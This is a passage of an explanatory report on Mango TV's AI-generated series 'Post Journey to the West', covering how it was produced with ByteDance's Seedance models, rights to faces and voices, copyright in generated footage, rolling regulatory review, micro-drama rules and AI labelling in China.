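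Upscaling increases the resolution of Seedance 2.0's output, which stops at 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels). A full high-definition frame has 2.25 times as many pixels, and a 4K frame has nine times as many. An upscaling model fills in the missing pixels with plausible detail, based on the sharp pictures in its training data. This works well for fur and stone, but on a face it may add pores or wrinkles that were not in the design.

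Lu told Liu that generation in the narrow sense might be only 40% of professional production. The rest was managing assets, working together, controlling costs, editing, repair, lip-sync and checking content. Lu did not say whether these were shares of time, money or difficulty and, as chief technology officer, had good reason to praise the part that Mango TV built itself. Still, a subscription to Seedance would not have been enough. Li had learned this in 2025 while working on a documentary about Taiwan's history. Mango TV's engineers generated video for it on an early version of the platform, then called Shanhai, and Li threw all of it away and started again.

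### The hero without a tail

Sun Xiaosheng moved naturally as a child in the early episodes. The adult character, who appeared at the end of the fourth episode and wore armor in the fifth, had a stiff face and wooden movements, even though the same people were running the same model with the same instructions.

The team suspected the armor was causing the problem, but generating the character without it made no difference. They rewrote the instructions, changed the references and specified which facial muscles should move. After about ten days, Li noticed that the adult had no tail. The art team had drawn the character in clothes and forgotten the tail. Adding a short one fixed the movement.

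According to Li, the model had treated the figure as a human actor in monkey makeup. The false hair and rubber pieces on such an actor's face hardly move, so the model made the character's face just as stiff. Li says that once the figure had a tail, the model treated it as an actual monkey. He tells this story in nearly every interview, usually to argue that AI is more than a tool and that directors should treat it as a colleague with its own understanding.

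Ordinary statistical association could explain why the Monkey King's design affected how Seedance made him move. Human actors have played him in Chinese film and television for decades, standing upright in armor and heavy makeup. If Seedance learned from such footage, a design resembling those actors would make the character move more like them, and a tail would make him move more like an animal or an animated character. This is a guess, since ByteDance has not said what the training data contained.

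The evidence that the tail mattered is fairly good. The acting had been consistently stiff for ten days, which is hard to put down to bad luck, and many other changes had failed before the crew changed this one thing and the fault went away. A single success can still be due to chance, and nobody has reported a proper test. That would mean generating perhaps 50 clips with the tail and 50 without, under otherwise identical conditions, and having people rate the acting without knowing what had changed.

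The fault was so expensive because the crew mistook a problem in the design for bad acting and worked on the acting. The same property that makes reference pictures useful also caused the fault, since a picture attached to every shot carries its mistakes into every shot. The model produces a clip even when the information it receives is contradictory or incomplete, and Li told Liu that it never flags the problem.

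### Scrapped episodes and a change of model

The crew finished the first two episodes, more than 80 minutes in all, then discarded and remade them because, according to Li, both the emotional logic and the story logic were wrong. Better software would not have prevented these problems. Starting over would have been very difficult in live action, with the sets gone and the actors on other jobs, and most producers would have tried to save the footage in the edit. This crew could start over because it still had the designs and the AI-generated "actors".

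紫牛新闻 reports that the crew also redid three and a half of the five episodes in the second batch in response to viewers' comments. About five and a half of the ten episodes aired by October had therefore been remade. Easy revision seems to have replaced some of the work that a finished script and rehearsals do in other productions. That is reasonable if the second version is better, but when the crew makes half the episodes twice, the speed of generating a single clip is a poor guide to how long an episode takes.

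Another problem was that the crew's main video model changed during production. Mango TV's first episode was put together in mid-June. The Next Web's *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.5, a 30-second native 4K AI video model* reported that ByteDance presented the model in late June, with a test version already open to business customers. The general release followed on 31 July. The 30-second clips that Huang Dou describes cannot be older than the test version, because Seedance 2.0 stopped at 15 seconds, so the crew switched at some point in the last ten weeks before the premiere.

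| | Seedance 2.0 | Seedance 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest single clip | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Reference images | 9 | 30 |
| Reference video clips | 3 | 10 |
| Reference audio clips | 3 | 10 |
| Highest native resolution | 720p | 4K, according to The Next Web |

The new version was more useful, but its pictures did not match the old ones. Ren described a difference in texture to 钛媒体. ByteDance had deliberately changed the look of materials, skin, eyes, lighting and color to make the results less artificial. A reference picture cannot prevent such a mismatch, because it specifies what Sun Xiaosheng looks like but each model renders fur and light in its own way. Differences in how skin looks are much harder for editors to hide than differences in color, which they can correct fairly easily.

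Regenerating all the early material would have been the cleanest solution, but the premiere was weeks away. Ren instead plans to keep improving the assets as the models improve, without starting over each time. She also argues that the early episodes will not simply become obsolete, because viewers care about the characters and the story. This is probably true of a series people already like. The problem will return in the remaining 20 episodes if ByteDance releases another version during the winter.

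### Three months, four months or nine

Press reports give several production times, most often the shortest. Most of the dates for the spring come from Ren's account in 钛媒体.

| Date in 2026 | Stage |
|---|---|
| March | Li and Mango TV discuss the project |
| April | Mango TV approves it (Li says May) |
| May | The script is still changing |
| Early June | A first sample falls short of what the team wants |
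| Mid-June | The first episode works |
| Late June | A test version of Seedance 2.5 becomes available |
| 31 July | ByteDance releases Seedance 2.5 |
| 31 August | The first five episodes begin to air |
| 4 October | The second five begin to air |

Mango TV had hoped to have a few episodes ready in June, but it had only one, with two and a half months left. Ren says the work went quickly once the designs were settled, but was rushed throughout.

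Ren and 刘 give April as the starting date, while Li gives May. The headline of 杨's interview, "Three months from approval to broadcast", fits only Li's date, and even then the period is three months and some weeks. Wang's figure of four months for the first five episodes covers approval, production, official review and release, so it fits the April date. Li also uses "three months" for the time in which the crew produced material for 15 episodes. In the interview with 余 nine days later, the number was 16 or 17. The three-month and four-month figures are compatible, because the first batch took four months from start to finish and the crew was already working on later episodes during the last three.

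It is less clear how finished those later episodes were. Li told 杨 on 2 September that ten of them were completely done and could go out at any time, but in October the makers told 紫牛新闻 that they had produced the five episodes of the second batch in 20 days. These claims could both be true if the "finished" episodes went back into production after the first reviews. The team planned to meet about viewers' reactions the week after Li's interview, which left enough time for 20 days of remaking before 4 October. The 20 days would then be the time spent heavily revising existing episodes, so the figure is weak evidence that the crew can create five new ones in under three weeks.

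Wang expected all 30 episodes to take eight to nine months. Counting from April, the crew would finish in December or January, in line with the plan to show the remaining episodes this winter. The crew made five episodes in the first four months, a little over one a month, and would have to make the other 25 at five or six a month. Li's 15 episodes in three months is about the same pace, so the target is plausible if the crew stops remaking more than half of what it finishes.

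Making the whole series in eight to nine months, compared with the one to two years that Liu gives for a conventional drama, makes *Post Journey to the West* between 1.3 and three times as fast. Comparing three months with two years would make it eight times as fast, but the three months cover only half a season. They also leave out the preparation. Li had tried the method on the Taiwan documentary the year before, and Mango TV has had an AI team since 2019, at first for recognizing and labeling what appears in its videos.

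### What the models still do badly

Li and Ren both regard keeping a character or a place consistent as largely solved. Lu is more cautious and told Liu that scenes still drift over long sequences, complicated movements often go wrong and small facial expressions lack subtlety. ByteDance lists similar problems for Seedance 2.5, namely the physical plausibility of complex motion and the stability of scenes in which several subjects interact. A battle with the armies of heaven involves both, so Li and Ren's assessment is fair for a single character in one place but too generous for crowd scenes.

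Li and Ren agree that acting is harder to get right than appearance. Li told Yu that the eyes in particular needed more emotional detail, and said the next problem to solve was the continuity of a performance. Ren told Zhang and Bai that subtext and slight changes of feeling are hard to generate with the models. The Peking University film scholar Chen Xuguang saw a similar weakness in *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, an AI-made film that opened in October. He praised its visuals but found that its performances lacked subtlety.

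Part of the difficulty comes from relying on reference pictures, which record what a character looks like but not what has just happened to them. If Sun Xiaosheng learns in one shot that the elders are dead, the next clip won't reflect this unless someone writes into the instructions how grief should show in the face and how much of it should remain ten seconds later. Good human actors carry the emotion from shot to shot without being told.

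Splitting the action into short clips reduces the errors that build up in a long clip, but it makes emotion harder to keep consistent because the mood has to match at every cut. An episode made of five-second shots has nearly 480 cuts. Seedance 2.5 can also continue from an existing clip, which should preserve the mood, and ByteDance says users can build videos of several minutes this way. In Huang Dou's experience, though, long clips with many shots go wrong in other ways. For now, a crew has to accept either inconsistent scenery in long clips or inconsistent emotion across short ones, and an editor can hide the second more easily.

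In ByteDance's tests, "emotion and expression" was among Seedance 2.0's best categories, with 4.00 out of 5 for both motion and following instructions. These scores do not necessarily contradict the complaints about acting, because the evaluators rated single clips of at most 15 seconds and did not assess continuity between clips. The model scored lower on "anthropomorphic motion", the category closest to a talking monkey, with 3.29 for motion and 2.86 for following instructions. On "surreal motion", its score for following instructions was lower still, at 2.71. A drama about a flying monkey therefore seems to need the kinds of motion its model handled worst, although each category apparently contained only about a dozen clips, so small differences mean little.

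Researchers have been working on the same problem on a smaller scale. ByteDance's paper *Seedance 1.0* (2025) described a model that produced several consecutive shots from one instruction, such as alternating views of two people in conversation, and kept the same subjects throughout. The tests for version 2.0 also covered errors in film grammar, such as the camera crossing the imaginary line between two characters so that they seem to swap sides. *PersonaShot* (August 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether people stay consistent across the shots of a generated story. It cites several other recent benchmarks for multi-shot video, and methods that tie the shots to a storyboard or build up the video step by step.

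Those methods resemble what Mango TV's crew did by hand. Much of the research is about measurement, which suggests that the field has not yet agreed on what good continuity is, let alone achieved it automatically. The methods are also far from producing a television episode. A story told in several shots can fit into one clip or a few, while the crew had to keep 40 minutes consistent in each of 30 episodes. They did this mostly through organization, with fixed designs, small tasks and people who looked at everything.

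Light Chaser Animation used no AI-generated imagery in its animated feature *Three Kingdoms: The Beginning*, released in 2026. Its president, Yu Zhou, told Xinhua at a screening in July that the tools available during production had not delivered consistent enough quality, and that the studio would use them once they did. This objection makes particular sense for Light Chaser because a character in conventional computer animation is a single digital model used in every shot, so details such as a tail don't disappear between shots. Mango TV could accept some inconsistency in return for replacing sets, cameras and actors, but Light Chaser would have had to give up some of the consistency it already had.

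## Clearing faces, voices and copyright

A reference picture keeps a character's face the same from clip to clip, and the easiest way to get such pictures is to photograph a real person from several angles. 林溪, who runs a studio making AI micro-dramas, says in 北京日报's *AI短剧何以“一张脸演百剧”？* (2026) that the industry has plenty of faces but lacks stable ones. The person photographed has a legal say in how others use the pictures, so a producer has to clear the faces and voices as well as the story before release. The producer also needs a claim to the finished footage, or anyone could copy it.

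### What Mango TV used

Anyone may adapt *Journey to the West* or its seventeenth-century sequel, because Chinese copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 50 years. But footage from the 1986 television version is still in copyright, and its actors have rights over the use of their faces.

The novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* is also free to adapt, but the makers of the micro-drama *梦回红楼* took material from its 1987 television version and gave AI-generated characters the features of 17 of its actors. In one scene, the family's matriarch kneels to her own granddaughter. The drama disappeared from its platform on the evening of 12 November 2026, after complaints spread online. Lawyers cited in *AI “盗脸”，不能只靠事后追责* (郑, 2026) saw possible violations of the actors' portrait rights, the interests of actors who have died, performers' rights and the copyright in the 1987 series. Mango TV's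 art team avoided these problems by drawing new characters and borrowing from much older paintings.

According to the summary printed above Li Dongshen's interview with Tencent Technology, the crew of *Post Journey to the West* based every face on a real person's and dubbed every character to keep the rights clear. Using real people makes some sense as a way to avoid disputes over likenesses, because a known person can sign a contract. When a model invents a face from a written description, nobody knows whom it may resemble.

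It is unclear what "every face" means when the main characters are monkeys. Li told 余 that the team had made all the character designs itself, which is compatible with the summary if the artists started from photographs and altered them. Mango Excellent Media disclosed that no live actors took part, according to 21世纪经济报道's *21专访：后西游记导演称AI打通边审边播* (2026). That can also be true, since people can lend their faces to a drama without acting in it.

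Nothing is known about what consent the crew obtained to use people's faces. Li discussed character design at length with 余 and 杨, but neither interview covers whose faces the crew used, what those people signed or what they were paid. It would be surprising if a state broadcaster had aired the series without contracts, but that is only a presumption, and "real faces" were not necessarily licensed.

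Licensing faces would have cost little. Recruiters told 北京日报 that an unknown person gets about 200 yuan ($30) for a year's use of their face, and an actor or model 800 to 1,000 yuan per micro-drama. At 1,000 yuan each, faces for all 340 characters stored by November would cost 340,000 yuan. A national broadcast, a possible second season and merchandise would probably raise the price, but a broadcaster should still be able to afford it.

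Chen reported that the crew also chose human dubbing partly to avoid copyright risks. The bigger risk was probably that a synthetic voice would sound like a particular person's, which in China is a matter of personal rights rather than copyright.

### When a likeness belongs to someone

China's Civil Code defines a portrait as any outward image by which others can recognize a particular person. Making, using or publishing one requires that person's consent, with exceptions for purposes such as news reporting. The code also forbids forging portraits with information technology. Article 1023 extends the protection to voices.

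Article 993 allows people to license their likenesses. Where a contract is unclear about how the company may use a portrait, the code requires judges to interpret it in the person's favor. If the contract sets no time limit, either side may end it with reasonable notice. A badly drafted license for a leading character's face could therefore leave a crew without the right to use it in a second season.

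An AI-generated face can infringe without exactly matching a real one. In a dispute over a face-swapped micro-drama, the Beijing Internet Court held that it was enough for the general public, or a particular group of people, to recognize the person, 郑 reports. Chambers' *Media & Entertainment 2026* (2026), a legal guide with a China chapter by the law firm Haiwen & Partners, adds that a producer is liable if it knew or should have known that viewers would probably connect the face with the real person. The court did not treat the technology's neutrality as an automatic excuse.

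This probably protects a producer whose character happens to look like a stranger, but a whole crew would find it much harder to argue that nobody had noticed a resemblance to a film star. The company that shows a drama may share the liability if it did not review the material reasonably, according to 凤凰网科技's *赵丽颖因肖像权纠纷起诉红果短剧* (2026), so Hunan TV had its own reason to care where Mango TV's faces came from.

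The courts treat voices in much the same way. In a case brought by a voice actor, a company had built a product using the actor's AI-processed voice without explicit permission. The court found that the actor's rights covered the AI-processed voice as long as listeners could identify the actor from its timbre, intonation and manner of speaking. By that reasoning, Mango TV would need a separate agreement to clone its actors' voices for later episodes, because an ordinary dubbing contract would not allow it.

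Chinese court rulings do not bind other courts, so similar cases can end differently. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes that should make the results more uniform. It covers generating recognizable digital likenesses without consent and imitating voices, according to 浙江日报's *AI短剧“盗脸”病，及早治* (2026). The internet regulator has also issued rules that require consent for AI-generated "digital humans", according to Tangermann's *The Chinese Streaming Industry Is Being Gutted by AI-Generated Shows*.

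### Actors whom viewers are meant to recognize

iQIYI's two *Soul Ferry* films of August 2026 took a different approach from Mango TV's. The original actors licensed their likenesses and voiced their own characters. Recognition was the whole point of using them, so there was no question of doing without their consent.

iQIYI had already announced in April that more than 100 artists had licensed their likenesses, voices and performance data for AI-generated work, Chambers reports. Each license applied to a particular project and role. If the *Soul Ferry* contracts followed that pattern, iQIYI would need new permission from the actors before using their digital versions in anything else.

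One actor's agreement can cover both the face and the voice of a character. Mango TV's method takes the face from one person and the voice from another, so each character needs consent from both. These people have far less bargaining power than a known actor, and the producer can replace them before release without the audience noticing. But they don't attract viewers, and a face chosen because it is unknown becomes a liability if viewers decide it looks like someone famous.

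### People who find themselves in a micro-drama

In March 2026, fans told the model 七海 (Qihai) that a character in the AI micro-drama *桃花簪* had her face. The character beat women and abused animals. The blogger 白菜 (Baicai), who posts pictures of traditional Chinese dress, recognized the face and costume of a greedy villain in the same drama. Baicai sued and settled before trial. Qihai's case was still pending in November.

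Qihai later noticed advertisements for other AI dramas whose characters had her proportions and even her mole, but differed from her in small details. She suspects that the makers of *桃花簪* trained a model on her pictures and that her face has now spread through China's main AI models. That is possible but unproven. Someone could have produced the same result by using her photographs as references and blending them with other faces, without retraining a model. The uncertainty is a problem for Qihai because she has to work out whom to sue.

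Famous people are easier to imitate and better able to sue. 郑 reports that when the news site 澎湃新闻 tested several image generators, a star's name was enough to produce a recognizable portrait. The actor Dilraba (迪丽热巴) won a case against two media companies over an AI-generated lookalike in a micro-drama. The actor Zhao Liying (赵丽颖) has sued the operator of Hongguo, its parent company in the ByteDance group and an individual. Her side alleges that AI dramas on the platform used her face in scenes and on covers, but no public court document has confirmed this. The court heard the case on 10 November, according to 21世纪经济报道's *艺人起诉短剧平台维权* (2026), and had not ruled when 浙江日报 wrote about it on 23 November.

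Hongguo reports that it blocked, removed or corrected 43,992 works with suspected likeness violations between April and October 2026, or about 205 a day. It says it caught 99% of them itself before release. That percentage covers only the works Hongguo acted on, so it doesn't measure how many violations the platform missed. Many of the works may also have contained no violation, since Hongguo itself decided which were suspect.

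Some of the resemblance is accidental. Attractive, regular faces are overrepresented in the models' training data, and producers pick the prettiest results, so AI characters tend to have the same few faces. A producer interviewed in 市象's *下架4万部，撞脸明星的AI短剧攻防战* (2026) kept getting warnings about celebrity lookalikes, which a single frame could trigger, although the team had its own script and licensed portraits. The warnings became much rarer when the team began buying licenses to real people's faces as the basis for its characters, though complicated movements still triggered some. This is only one producer's account, but it is the best available evidence for Mango TV's approach.

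Some producers also use licenses to get around the law, by buying the faces of ordinary people who look like stars. The lookalike's consent is genuine, but it may not protect the producer under the Beijing court's test if viewers recognize the star. Recruiters in the face trade ask applicants for a bare-faced photograph before anyone has signed a contract. 新京报's *AI短剧人脸交易与授权风险调查* (2026) found faces on sale from 50 yuan, including those of minors.

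### The quarrel over Seedance

A producer that clears every picture it uploads may still not know which pictures ByteDance used to train Seedance. Disney and Paramount Skydance sent ByteDance cease-and-desist letters in February 2026, soon after version 2.0 came out. Users had been sharing clips of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob SquarePants, Ars Technica reported in *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). ByteDance promised safeguards to stop the model from generating such characters and deepfakes of celebrities. By mid-March it had suspended the worldwide release over disputes with Hollywood and Japanese rights holders, according to the AI-written digest attached to Caixin's *China’s Short-Drama Makers Rush to Ride AI Boom as Production Costs Plunge* (2026).

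A filter for celebrities would not have stopped Mango TV from using an unknown person's face, and it would not prove that the person had agreed. It covers the likenesses most likely to lead to a lawsuit, while people like Qihai have to find out for themselves that their likenesses were used.

Chinese courts have so far been more tolerant of training AI models on copyrighted material than of output that reproduces it. In a Hangzhou case about the Japanese superhero Ultraman, the court refused to order an AI company to delete all the Ultraman material from its training data. It reasoned that the training might be fair use if there was no evidence that it exploited the work's original expression, interfered with its normal use or unreasonably harmed the owner. In another Ultraman case, an AI service lost because it had generated images substantially similar to the character. A Shanghai court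 also ruled against people who had trained and published small add-on models for reproducing an animated character called Medusa.

For *Post Journey to the West*, the more immediate risk is therefore that a shot will resemble a protected character, regardless of what ByteDance trained its model on. Basing the designs on old murals and scroll paintings reduces that risk but cannot remove it, because the model generates every detail the references don't specify.

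### Who owns a generated episode

Under Chinese copyright law an AI system cannot be an author, so Mango TV has to show that people made the creative choices. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected an AI-generated picture because its maker had designed the visual elements, chosen and ordered the prompts, adjusted the settings and selected the final version. In a 2024 ruling, the court looked for evidence that the user could control and reasonably foresee the result. In another case the claimant lost because they had kept no original records and could not repeat the process that produced the picture.

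These rulings concern still images, but the crew of *Post Journey to the West* should be able to meet the same standard, because it created its own designs and rejected many clips. The human script, voices and editing would probably give the drama some protection even if a court refused to protect an individual clip.

A Wuhan court has held a company liable for copying an entire AI-assisted drama, made up of 47 very short episodes lasting about an hour in total, according to 经视直播's *湖北首例AI短剧著作权侵权案宣判* (2026). The company had reposted the drama one day after its release, with a new title and added advertisements. The case was easy because the company had used the original footage. A rival who generated a new monkey with a similar face and a similar story would be much harder to beat in court. Producers told 央广网, in *AI内容失范与版权维权破局之路* (2026), that similar script theft was already happening, with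 others turning original scripts for live-action dramas into AI versions before the originals came out.

### Will AI make rights easier to defend?

Li expects legal protection to become easier because, according to the Tencent Technology summary, an algorithm should be able to check the prompts, the reference pictures and how the model combined them. Filming with a camera leaves no comparable record of where an idea came from.

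Li is largely right about producers who need to prove their own authorship. 人民日报 (2026) advises people who adapt classics with AI to keep every prompt, setting and revision as core evidence, both for claiming copyright and for answering accusations of infringement. The claimant who had no records illustrates the risk of not doing so. But the crew keeps its prompts secret, and a lawsuit might force it to disclose them. The crew could also find it difficult to repeat the process because of the model's randomness and the change of version during production.

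The records are less useful in a dispute about a face. They could show that the crew started from a consenting person's likeness and never typed a star's name, which might help establish what the crew knew. Even with clean records, the court would still want to know whom viewers recognize in the finished picture. Mango TV's files also wouldn't show what ByteDance put into the model.

Li's argument is weakest for people whose faces are used without permission, because the evidence is on the computers of those who used them. The law professor 郭旨龙 and the lawyer 刘轶圣 told 央广网 that face swaps, cloned voices and AI-rewritten scripts are hidden, easy to mass-produce and hard to trace, and that gathering proof is far harder than in ordinary film piracy. The kind of audit Li imagines would require producers to keep honest records and hand them over. On 9 November Hongguo began helping creators manage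 the ownership of their virtual characters. This could give courts records to check, but a creator who stole a face has little reason to file accurate ones.

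## Getting approval and labelling AI content

Mango TV needed official permission to air *Post Journey to the West*. The rules for television dramas and micro-dramas have no separate approval route for AI productions. The route depends on episode length and, for micro-dramas, also on budget and subject, so an AI-generated drama goes before the same reviewers as a comparable live-action one. AI does affect how quickly a producer can respond to reviewers and how much material the reviewers have to get through.

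### The ordinary route to a television channel

A company that wants to make a television drama first files the project with the regulator, which publishes the filing. Until recently the company also needed a drama production licence. By 2022 some Beijing districts no longer required the single-drama licence for projects with a published filing, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. In June 2025 NRTA Order 15 abolished drama production licences nationwide. Producers still need a general licence to make programmes, and channels may not air a drama from a company without one.

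The company then makes the whole series and submits it. Reviewers watch the finished episodes and can approve them, refuse them or ask for changes. An approved drama receives a distribution licence, and only then can a channel schedule it. The company therefore pays for every episode before it knows whether the drama can be shown. With live action, the cheap ways to address an objection are to cut the scene or dub new lines over the existing footage.

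### What the 21 measures changed

The 21 measures, which the NRTA issued in August 2025, loosened several parts of this system. Chen called them "newly introduced" two days after the premiere, but they were a year old by then.

Most of the changes have nothing to do with AI. According to 鉅亨網, the central one ended the limit of 40 episodes per series, although longer series face a special review to keep out padding. The NRTA also dropped the compulsory one-year gap between seasons, relaxed its controls on costume drama and encouraged satellite channels to open slots for good micro-dramas. Ending the one-year gap could help Mango TV, which has saved its characters and doesn't have to wait for actors to become free for a second season.

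Under other changes, the NRTA and the provincial regulator are to review prime-time satellite dramas at the same time, and reviewers get less time to decide on a finished series. Experts get involved early for subjects such as history and medicine.

Chen gives the clearest description of rolling review. Producers no longer have to complete a seasonal or serialized drama before review, and can make, submit and revise it in stages. Each episode is still reviewed before it airs, but the first episodes can air before reviewers have seen the ending.

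Both 杨 and IT之家 call *Post Journey to the West* the first series to use this method since the measures came out. If so, a year passed before anyone tried it, which suggests that live-action producers had little use for it. Live-action crews can film later episodes while earlier ones are airing, as American series have long done, but producers have to keep the cast and sets available, which is expensive. Li Dongshen overstated the difficulty when he told 杨 that a conventional crew cannot stop halfway, wait for a few episodes to air and then carry on shooting.

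### Five episodes at a time

Mango TV spoke to the regulator before production began. Ren Xu told 钛媒体 that the team had reported to NRTA leaders, who gave guidance on the choice of story, its future direction and support for the production. The first five episodes went through official review and aired as a separate chapter. Mango TV and Hunan TV then collected viewers' comments for the crew.

According to Li, viewers could change a lot about the series. Some had found the pace slow, which Li considered a fair criticism, and editors can often fix pace by recutting. The later scripts had not been written, and Li promised to change the plot if viewers suggested a more interesting story. But Li would keep the message that "everything is the best arrangement" and ruled out *mogai*, adaptation that distorts a classic beyond recognition.

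It is less clear how far the regulator would let the story change. Under the Micro-drama Measures, the producer of an expensive or sensitive title must file again after changing the main characters' roles or the story's overall direction. If long series face a similar limit, viewers could get a faster plot or a different villain, but probably not a hero who refuses the pilgrimage.

Reviewers had little time with the second batch. They had about a week with the final versions if the crew's 20 days of work on it came after the meeting about viewers' comments, which was no earlier than 7 September. By comparison, regulators have up to 20 days to decide on a single expensive micro-drama. Reviewers may have watched each episode as the crew finished it, which would fit the idea of rolling review.

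A schedule like this depends on cheap revision. Ren compares the method to American television, where producers also adjust a series once they see how viewers respond, but says that changing AI footage costs far less than reshooting. The crew calls back only the voice actors, and only if the lines change. Li made a similar point at the event Chen covered, saying that film crews lock their scripts because changes are expensive, whereas with AI "revising the script becomes easy."

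A producer who can replace a scene in a day can respond quickly to censors' objections as well as viewers' complaints. That gives the producer less reason to avoid risky material, but also less reason to defend it when a censor objects. Ten episodes are too few to show which effect is stronger.

### If a later batch fails review

When 杨 asked Li about rolling review, Li did not mention that a later batch might fail, and it is unclear what would happen if one did. The Micro-drama Measures offer a rough guide. A regulator that refuses an expensive micro-drama must explain why in writing. If it wants changes, it lists them in writing, and the producer makes them and resubmits the drama. The producer may not take it to another regulator in the meantime. The NRTA can also order changes to a drama, or stop its broadcast, on public interest grounds.

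If regulators treat a long series the same way, a failed batch would most likely mean a delay while Mango TV generates it again. The company is fairly well protected against delays because each batch so far has been a chapter with its own ending, and it announced the October date only five days ahead. An outright refusal would be much worse, because viewers would be left with an unfinished story.

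Rolling review also limits the changes reviewers can ask for. Suppose they object to something in episode 12 that follows from episode 3. With a complete series they could ask for changes to both, but under rolling review episode 3 has already aired, though Mango TV could still replace the version on its streaming platform. This may help explain why the first series to try the method came from a state broadcaster that had discussed the story with the NRTA beforehand. An independent studio might have to show regulators a complete script first, and it would then lose much of the flexibility that Li and Ren praise.

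### Three classes of micro-drama

The series would have counted as a micro-drama if Mango TV had cut each episode into three parts of about 13 minutes. The Micro-drama Measures came into force on 1 September 2026, the day after the premiere. The final text, in 新华社's *9月1日起，《微短剧发展管理办法》正式施行* (2026), covers micro-dramas on every kind of screen, including those in cars and on wearable devices, and sorts them into three classes.

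| | Class one | Class two | Class three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which titles | Large budget, or a sensitive subject on any budget | Medium budget, ordinary subject | Low budget, ordinary subject |
| Before production | Compulsory public filing | Provinces may require filing | No filing |
| Who reviews the finished drama | Provincial regulator or NRTA | Provincial regulator or NRTA | The platform or channel that shows it |
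| What approval brings | Distribution licence | Approval document with a number | Programme number |

Sensitive subjects include politics, the military, diplomacy, religion, ethnic affairs, the courts and the police. A low-budget comedy set in a police station may therefore need the same licence as an expensive costume drama. A fantasy about Buddhist scriptures might also need one if regulators decided that it counted as religious.

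The Measures do not give the budget thresholds in yuan. The NRTA sets them separately and can adjust them as the industry changes, which it will probably have to do as AI lowers production costs. A battle in heaven once required a budget large enough to require official review. If AI makes the same battle cheap, a drama with the same content can fall into class three, which platforms review.

A platform that approves a class-three title must report it to the regulator's online system. Any other platform that wants to show the same drama must review its own version and issue its own number. Every platform must also have an editor-in-chief responsible for content and check its recommendation algorithms regularly. For short amateur videos that resemble micro-dramas, the Measures require only monitoring and a quick response to problems.

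Micro-dramas also have a shared mark, the "moss flower", which came into use on the same day as the Measures. According to 中国网, the name comes from a poem by the Qing dynasty writer Yuan Mei about moss flowers that are as small as grains of rice but try to bloom like peonies. The mark identifies a title as a micro-drama whether its cast is human or generated, so viewers cannot use it to recognise AI content.

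### Visible and embedded AI labels

China's internet regulator, the NRTA and two ministries issued separate rules on AI labels, which have been in force since September 2025. They require both a visible label and an embedded one. The visible label is text, sound or a graphic that people can notice. On a video, it must appear in the opening picture and near the player, and it may also appear in the middle or at the end. The embedded label is in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the picture and sound. It records that the content is AI-generated, which service made it and a reference number.

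Platforms must check each uploaded file for the embedded label and show viewers a notice if they find it. If the label is missing but the uploader declares the use of AI, the platform marks the file as possibly AI-generated. If the platform itself finds signs of AI, it marks the file as suspected AI-generated content.

Labels embedded in a file's metadata are easy to lose. When an editor joins hundreds of clips and exports an episode, the clips' metadata usually does not carry over, so somebody has to add a new label to the finished file. The rules forbid removing or falsifying labels, but recording the screen is enough to remove the metadata. People watching on Hunan TV can't inspect the file, so only the visible label is useful to them.

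The new Measures add a stricter requirement for micro-dramas, which must carry a prominent notice on every episode. This requirement does not apply to 40-minute episodes. The 2025 rules target internet services, so they cover the version on Mango TV, but it is less clear how they apply to a satellite broadcast.

It is also unclear what label *Post Journey to the West* carried on screen, as neither Chen nor 杨 describes one. Anhui TV's *The Tale of Peach Blossom Pool*, by contrast, had the words "AI-made" in its opening titles. Few viewers of the Hunan series can have been misled, because its publicity was largely about AI. Labels are more useful on a cheap drama that could pass for live action. Even then, viewers can't tell from a plain "AI-made" label whether the producer generated the whole cast or only the backgrounds, or whether the people whose faces appear agreed to it.

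### Do regulators remove AI dramas more often?

At the September briefing, the NRTA said it had removed 68,000 micro-dramas so far in 2026 and had platforms act against more than 1,200 accounts. 高 reports that more than 90% of the content involved was AI-made. The NRTA also said that over 90% of releases were AI-made, so its figures do not clearly show that AI dramas were over-represented in the content it targeted.

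But "over 90%" is too imprecise to show whether AI dramas really cause more trouble than live-action ones. That would require exact numbers of releases and removals for both kinds. If AI accounted for 91% of releases and 99% of removals, regulators would be about ten times as likely to remove an AI title as a live-action one. With the two percentages reversed, they would be about a tenth as likely. If the industry association's second-quarter figures count titles, they put AI's share of releases from January to August below 80%, which would mean regulators removed AI dramas at more than twice the rate of live-action ones.

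人民日报 reports that by 1 December there had been 195,000 removals for harmful or vulgar content, 280,000 for formulaic content and 42,000 for stolen faces or voices. Yicai Global's *China Cracks Down on Micro-Drama Boom, Tightens Safeguards to Protect Minors* (2026) presents these as numbers of dramas. But the Chinese unit, *buci*, counts instances, so a title that three platforms take down can count three times. September's figure of 68,000 counted titles, so the rise to 195,000 is not evidence that enforcement nearly tripled in the autumn.

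Together, the three December figures come to 517,000, more than the 490,000 micro-dramas released in the first nine months of the year. Regulators can hardly have removed most of the market, so much of the total must be repeated removals or titles from earlier years. The national figure for stolen faces and voices is smaller than Hongguo's own count of likeness cases, perhaps because it leaves out works that a platform blocked before release or had corrected rather than removed.

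### The eight measures of 1 December

The NRTA published the December totals when it launched a special campaign against problems in micro-dramas. Its aim, according to Xinhua's *China to step up regulation on micro-dramas with vulgar, harmful content* (2026), is to curb the pursuit of views at the expense of quality. 新京报 prints the eight measures in full:

1. Platforms must clear out harmful and vulgar dramas, such as those that flaunt wealth or dwell on violence, along with their titles and advertising.
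2. They must sharply reduce the share of stock plots, such as domineering bosses, rebirth and time travel, and stop their algorithms from favoring them.
3. Children's micro-dramas get a stricter review, and platforms must improve the modes they offer for minors.
4. Platforms must stop paying people to watch by the end of the year and remind viewers more often to take a break.
5. Individuals must upload micro-dramas through a dedicated entry point, and platforms must review all of them.
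6. Platforms must review everything before showing it, with human reviewers, and deal with problems in their back catalogues.
7. Regulators will check whether platforms have the right licences and stay within them.
8. Penalties will include public criticism and suspension of new episodes.

None of the eight measures mentions AI, but several will affect producers of AI content more than others because of how much they release. The measure against stock plots may affect them most, since so many AI titles copy live-action hits. The measure on individual uploads closes a gap in the September rules, under which platforms were asked only to monitor amateur work. The distinction between amateur and professional work had become hard to apply, because a person with a subscription to a video model can now make something that looks professional.

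The campaign does not cover *Post Journey to the West* because its episodes are too long, but it extends well beyond video companies. The shopping platforms Taobao and Pinduoduo and the delivery company Meituan sent representatives to the launch meeting.

### Should platforms review the cheapest dramas?

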